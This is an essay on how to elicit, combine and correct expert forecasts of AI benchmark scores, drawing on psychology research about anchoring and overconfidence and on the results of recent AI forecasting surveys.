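People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measurements, found an average effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which remained large after a correction for unpublished results. Experience doesn't prevent it. *Anchoring effect* describes an experiment with trial judges who had more than 15 years of experience on average. Those who considered a prosecutor's demand for 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who considered a low demand.

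A good forecast should usually start from the benchmark's latest score. Forecasters go wrong when they adjust too little from that score or when it is out of date. One contestant recalled that Hypermind's entry form showed the current scores, and guessed that this lowered the less informed forecasters' predictions.

According to Epoch AI, some respondents with lower forecasts for SWE-bench Verified seemed to start from the old record of 55% instead of o3's 71.7%. The survey's revenue figure was also partly out of date. If respondents had expected the same growth from the correct figure, the error in their revenue forecasts would have been only about 40% smaller.

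### Ranges that are too narrow

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that in most experiments, people's 90% ranges contain the true value only 30% to 60% of the time. They tested whether expertise helps by giving the same 40 questions to 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half the questions were about the industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other.

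Experts' ranges were closer to the truth than novices' but also narrower. These two effects cancelled out, so both groups were about equally overconfident, although both had expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices.

Steinhardt noted that the AI experts' distribution for MATH in the XPT was narrower than the superforecasters' but better centred. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was almost the same as his own, but their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. He attributed the difference to practice, because novices underestimate how wide their forecast ranges need to be.

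Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, offer one explanation for why people give ranges that are too narrow. Their participants had a fairly good idea of how much outcomes vary around their average, and knew they were unsure where that average lay, but didn't know how to include that second uncertainty in their answers. Suppose a researcher knows that benchmark records typically end up within 10 points of the trend, but her estimate of the trend could be 15 points off. Her range should reflect a combined error of √(10² + 15²), or about 18 points. If she counts only the 10, her range will be little more than half as wide as it should be.

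Forecasters don't always give ranges that are too narrow. The AI Digest survey's 80% ranges contained the benchmark results about 80% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues describe professional auditors whose 98% ranges contained the true account balance 93% of the time. The auditors knew account balances well and had detailed training in probability, so it isn't clear which of the two helped.

### Mistakes about the test and the laboratories

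A forecaster can also be wrong about the test's maximum score, the meaning of the question or the plans of the companies that publish scores. Psychology experiments provide less evidence about these errors, but forecasters' written reasons in the AI surveys contain many examples.

Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above the maximum implied by the survey's materials. They may have disagreed with that maximum, but their written reasons led Epoch AI's reviewer to suspect that they hadn't considered a limit. The information about the maximum was in a "more info" section, which people can easily skip.

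Haran's dissertation tested a format that divides the whole range of possible values into intervals, which makes the limits of the range hard to overlook. Respondents spread 100% of probability among the intervals. In the experiments, ranges derived from these answers contained the truth significantly more often than ordinary 90% ranges did. Hu and Simmons (2023) called the approach promising but re-examined whether it reduces overconfidence, so organisers shouldn't rely on it for that purpose. It also works badly if organisers set the upper limit too low. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, models solved tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible, so a limit that excluded those tasks would have been too low.

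Different readings of a question are harder to detect, because the answers look like ordinary disagreement. In the OECD surveys, experts' ratings split according to how they read the question, and one person's ratings even changed between rounds because they read it differently. The AI Digest's revenue question asked for annualised revenue, which is the current rate scaled to a full year. How respondents read it could be checked only from their written explanations. Of the 33 explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two to the whole year's revenue and 22 to neither.

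People can also understand a question but disagree about what the test requires. On OSWorld, respondents with low forecasts thought systems would need to interpret images of the screen. Epoch AI's reviewer replied that systems could do many of the tasks without the graphical interface, though probably few people knew this at the time.

A published score depends on what a laboratory chooses to work on and announce. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that a model will be able to score at least 75%, but only a 50% chance that anyone will run the test and publish the result. Her forecast for the published record should be 40%. If she is wrong about the laboratory's motives, the forecast is wrong even if she judged the technology perfectly. Cybench respondents expected companies to hide high scores. On SWE-bench Verified, some correctly expected companies to optimise for the test but still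 predicted too high a score. The simplest remedy is to pay an independent tester in advance, which raises the chance of a published result from 50% to near 100%.

### Who agrees to answer

People who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to follow AI newsletters and to enjoy a survey about AI. Suppose 500 invited experts expect a score of 80% and another 500 expect 50%. If 40% of the optimists and 10% of the sceptics respond, the average answer is 74%, while the average for everyone invited is 65%. Inviting ten times as many people would reduce the margin of error but leave the average answer at 74%.

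The direction of selection bias depends on where organisers recruit forecasters. A call in an AI safety newsletter attracts people who think AI will soon be very powerful, while a list of senior professors may leave out the engineers who have seen next year's models. Epoch AI's reviewer thought the AI Digest respondents were probably more optimistic about short-term progress than almost anyone else. Yet they underestimated AI companies' revenue by half. They also expected far more public concern about technology than there was, which the reviewer compared with the complaint that technologists overestimate the importance of their own technology.

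Organisers can report forecasts separately by field, employer and general expectations about AI. If the subgroups agree, recruitment matters less.

### Do experts always underestimate AI?

Many of the best-known misses are underestimates. The median forecast was too low on seven of the nine benchmark questions in Hypermind's first round and the AI Digest survey. If each direction were equally likely and the questions independent, seven or more underestimates would occur about 9% of the time. The difference in size is more striking, since the largest underestimate was 38 points and the largest overestimate was seven.

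Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress, for example on SWE-bench Verified, robustness to altered pictures and, in some analyses, earlier Metaculus questions about AI. Their errors can switch direction within weeks. Before OpenAI announced o3, the median forecast for FrontierMath was far too low, and afterwards it was somewhat too high. Forecasters may react too little to steady progress and too much to a dramatic announcement. This would explain both errors, whereas a general tendency to underestimate AI can't explain the second.

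The way researchers build benchmarks also makes experts more likely to underestimate future scores. A new test is only interesting if current systems do badly on it, and some developers remove the questions that those systems can answer. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of solving each problem every time it tries. If a developer runs it once on 1,000 problems and keeps only the 700 or so it fails, its initial score on the new test is 0%. Running the same system again would raise the score to about 30% without any progress in AI. In practice, the increase is smaller because the problems a system fails are usually hard for it.

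Once a new test is published, companies tune their models for it. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise the score on SWE-bench Verified. A trend based on the years before publication leaves this effort out. Forecasting contests mostly cover tests that are about to get unusual attention, because organisers want questions on which new scores will appear. Organisers rarely ask about tests that nobody works on, whose scores may hardly improve.

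Large misses also receive more attention than good forecasts. Suppose the current record on each of 100 tests is 10%, and the median forecast for each is 20%. Half of the results turn out lower than forecast and half higher. Since a record can't fall, no forecast can be more than 10 points too high, but some may be 50 points too low. If commentators write only about errors larger than 10 points, they will write only about underestimates, even though half of the forecasts were too high.

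Anyone who planned around the MATH forecast was badly misled, however the test had been chosen. But the two selection effects are good reasons not to add 20 points to every expert forecast. Although experts have underestimated AI in many forecasts about language and mathematics since 2021, that doesn't tell us how wrong the next forecast will be.

### Answering alone, then talking

A group's average is more accurate than its typical member only if the members make different mistakes. If each of n experts has an error with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, the standard error of their average is

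σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If eleven experts' errors each have a standard deviation of 20 points and are uncorrelated, the error in their average forecast has a standard deviation of 6 points. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, it is 15 points, and even an unlimited number of experts couldn't reduce it below 14. Experts who hear a confident colleague before answering are likely to share that colleague's error.

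The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") both collect private answers first. In IDEA, experts research the question and answer alone, see everyone's answers without names, discuss the differences, and then answer again in private. The organisers combine the revised answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. In a 1999 review of experiments on Delphi, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 12 in which it beat a simple combination of the first answers, two in which it did worse and two in which they tied.

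None of those experiments was about predicting benchmark scores several years ahead, and private first answers don't remove errors that experts already share. AI researchers read the same papers, so their errors would be correlated even if they never spoke. Second answers also have to be practical to give. None of the OECD's 11 experts revised a long list of ratings after their meeting, so it would be more realistic to ask for new answers only on the questions with the largest disagreements.

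### Asking for the range first

Some protocols, including IDEA, ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess. This order is meant to stop people from setting a range too close to a best guess they have already named. The evidence for it is mixed. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) cites one experiment in which giving the best guess first made ranges less overconfident, and another in which the order made no difference.

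There is better support for asking about the two ends of the range separately. The organiser asks for a value that the result has a 10% chance of falling below, and then for one that it has a 10% chance of exceeding, instead of asking for an 80% range. The two methods should give the same range, but in an experiment cited in an essay co-written by Mandelkern, ranges from the single question contained the truth 39% of the time and those from separate questions 57%, a large improvement but still well short of 80%. Considering each end separately probably helps people think of more reasons for both low and high results.

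Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested a four-step procedure on 79 experts in public health and ecology. The experts gave a low value, a high value and a best guess, then stated their confidence that the range contained the truth. Across three studies, ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68% of the time. The advantage over the usual procedure was 0.61 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.04 to 1.18, so the real benefit could be tiny.

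The confidence level requested also affects whether people's ranges are too narrow or too wide. In an experiment by Budescu and Du, reported in the 2020 paper, people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide. Alpert and Raiffa had earlier found that only about a third of 50% ranges contained the truth. LEAP asks for 50% ranges, and since these results conflict on whether such ranges are too wide or too narrow, LEAP's own resolved questions will be a better guide.

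### Showing the past trend

Adding more data to a chart of past scores can make forecasts worse. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students exponential series of three, five or seven numbers. All versions of a series started and ended at the same values. For example, one version was 3, 20 and 148, and another had seven numbers running from 3 to 148. The correct continuation was about 8,100, but the curves fitted to the students' answers imply a typical answer of about 780 after three numbers, 440 after five and 320 after seven. Extra numbers make the steps between them smaller, so the growth looks slower.

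The way organisers describe the trend also affects the answers. When Schonger and Sele replaced "grows by 26% a day" with "doubles every three days", the median answer rose from 15,000 to 256,000, still only a quarter of the right number. When they asked how long it would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was exactly right. This supports asking for dates when forecasting AI progress, though the researchers surveyed in 2022 gave dates that were too late for several milestones. Questions about dates are also subject to the wording effect that roughly halved or doubled waiting times.

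Lammers and colleagues asked some participants to estimate coronavirus cases 15 days ahead in five three-day steps, because cases doubled every three days. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who answered in one step. But in an earlier experiment by Wagenaar and Timmers, estimating year by year instead of in one large step didn't change how much people underestimated growth. The difference is probably because the coronavirus participants knew the doubling time and had steps that matched it. A panel forecasting a score for 2030 could estimate each year in turn, but nobody knows the right growth factor to give the panel.

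An easier option is to ask experts to predict failure rates instead of scores. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people misjudge falling series much less than rising ones. If a system's score rises from 60% to 80% and then 90%, its failure rate halves each time, from 40% to 20% and then 10%. The next step, 5%, is easier to see from the failure rates than from the scores. This only works in the upper part of the scale. Near the bottom, a rise in score from 2% to 5% lowers the failure rate from 98% to 95%, which looks like almost no change.

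### Stating the preparation effort

Organisers should say how much money, time and tuning forecasters should assume, because these can change a score by more than several years of progress would. In the extrapolation for SWE-bench Verified, the low-effort and high-effort forecasts for the same month were 33 points apart. If half of a panel assumed low effort and half assumed high effort, the median would not be a valid forecast for either level.

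No controlled test seems to have measured how much such instructions help. The OECD's experience suggests that a budget alone isn't enough, since its experts still disagreed about what kind of system they were rating and whether progress during the preparation year counted. An organiser could measure the effect by giving a random half of the panel a low budget and the other half a high one. If the two halves gave the same forecast, the experts would probably be ignoring the budget.

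### Weighting experts by their results

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions or will soon learn them, and each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every question. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below her 5% quantile, 45% between that and her median, 45% between her median and her 95% quantile, and 5% above it. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from these shares at least as much as she did. An information score rewards narrow ranges, and her weight is the product of the two scores. Experts below a minimum calibration score can get no weight.

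An invented example with two experts and ten test questions shows how severe this is. One result falls below the first expert's range, four in the lower part, four in the upper part and one above, which gives her a calibration score of about 0.83. The second expert's counts are zero, two, three and five, which give him a score of about 0.0006. Unless his ranges are much more informative than hers, she gets more than a thousand times his weight.

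In risk analysis, where Cooke's model is widely used, weighting experts by performance has generally done better than weighting them equally. The advantage shrinks when researchers test the weights on questions they didn't use to set them, which is the fairer comparison.

The model treats test questions as independent, which is a particular problem for AI forecasts. The second expert's five misses could all come from one new language model that raised five scores at once. He would then have made one mistake, but the calculation would count five. Experts who happened to be optimistic that year would dominate the next forecast, when optimism might be wrong. Test questions should therefore cover several years and kinds of AI, and a panel could limit how much any one expert counts. Suitable questions are also hard to find, since experts may already know published scores. Unpublished results,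 or scores due within a few weeks, would work better.

### Medians, averages and combined ranges

Suppose five experts forecast 20%, 22%, 25%, 30% and 90%. Their median is 25% and their average is about 37%. The median is safer if the last expert misread the question, but if she works at a laboratory and has seen an unreleased model, it discards the most valuable answer. Experts can't always say what they know, but a written explanation would often show which case applies. Without explanations, the median seems the better default, and in the XPT it was much more accurate than the typical forecaster. Organisers should also publish the individual answers, so that readers can see outliers such as the 90%.

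Combining ranges is harder. If one expert's 90% range is 30% to 40% and another's is 60% to 70%, averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives 45% to 55%, a range neither expert considers likely. Taking the lowest and highest ends, called the envelope, gives 30% to 70%, and averaging the two experts' probabilities gives nearly the same range. Park and Budescu compared averages, medians, envelopes and averaged probabilities on data from earlier experiments, and found that combining ranges can reduce the usual overconfidence. With a large panel, though, the envelope depends on the two most extreme people and soon covers almost the whole scale.

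### Correcting new forecasts by past errors

If a panel's past forecasts have been too low, the organisers can raise its next forecast by the average past error.

| Earlier test | Forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 20 | 0.85 |
| B | 50% | 65% | 15 | 0.62 |
| C | 45% | 70% | 25 | 1.05 |
| D | 70% | 75% | 5 | 0.25 |
| Average | – | – | 16 | 0.69 |

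The panel now forecasts 60% for a fifth test. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds raises this to 75%. Adding 16 points gives nearly the same result here, but would turn a forecast of 90% into an impossible 106%, while the log-odds method gives 95%. The spread of the past errors, of which there are only four, also gives a 90% range of 55% to 88% for the corrected forecast. This may reflect the uncertainty better than the range the experts would have given.

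If progress keeps exceeding the panel's forecasts and the result is 74%, the correction reduces the error from 14 points to one. If progress slows and the result is 52%, the original forecast of 60% is eight points too high, the corrected forecast of 75% is 23 points too high, and the result falls outside the range. The correction relies on the next error resembling the earlier ones, so it fails when the pace of progress changes.

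Correcting for a panel's past underestimates also fails if the panel has already learned from them. Suppose the experts notice that their earlier forecasts were too low and raise the new one to 75% themselves. The correction then raises it to 86%. If the actual score is 74%, the correction has turned a 1-point miss into a 12-point miss. Organisers should check whether the panel has seen its past errors, and could apply only half of the correction until they have more data.

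The size of the correction depends heavily on which past errors are averaged. The next table shows the AI Digest forecasts for 2025, corrected using Hypermind's errors from 2022. One version uses the average error over all four Hypermind benchmarks, 0.58 in log-odds, and the other uses only the error on MATH, 1.94.

| Benchmark | Original forecast | Corrected by the average | Corrected by MATH alone | Result |
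|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 54% | 82% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 93% | 98% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 73% | 91% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 74% | 92% | 82% |
| Average error, in points | 10 | 8 | 22 | – |

Correcting the forecasts by all four errors would have helped slightly, while correcting them by the well-known miss on MATH alone would have more than doubled the average error. The two surveys had different participants, so nobody would have planned this exact correction. But people who raise every AI forecast because of that miss are informally making a similar one.

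### Can experts predict research at all?

The most serious objection to these remedies is that nobody should trust the forecasts even after they are corrected. Predicting AI scores means predicting discoveries, and a researcher who knew what the next discovery was would already be working on it. Being good at research also doesn't obviously make someone good at predicting it, and few researchers ever have their predictions scored. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed experts about forecasting methods, and those experts considered statistical methods more promising than judgement, which they saw mainly as a useful supplement.

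This objection is partly right. Benchmark forecasts five or ten years ahead have no record of success, and the XPT participants didn't beat simple mechanical rules across all their resolved questions. But vague targets may explain many of the older failures. Over about a year, the AI Digest forecasts were closer to the actual scores than a forecast of "no change" on all five benchmarks. Scores also often rise without a discovery, through known methods, more computing power and more effort, which experts can know about before the results appear.

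Planners who don't ask experts still rely on a prediction. A ministry planning a syllabus, for example, may assume that AI will stay as it is today or that it will keep improving at its recent pace. Organisers can test whether experts do better than these two assumptions by recording all three forecasts and scoring them by the same rule.

McKenzie and colleagues cite a study of exchange-rate forecasts in which experts tended to predict values and directions better than informed novices, but the experts' 90% ranges were no more reliable. If the same holds for AI, organisers should centre the forecast on the experts' median and base the width of the range on how wrong earlier forecasts were.
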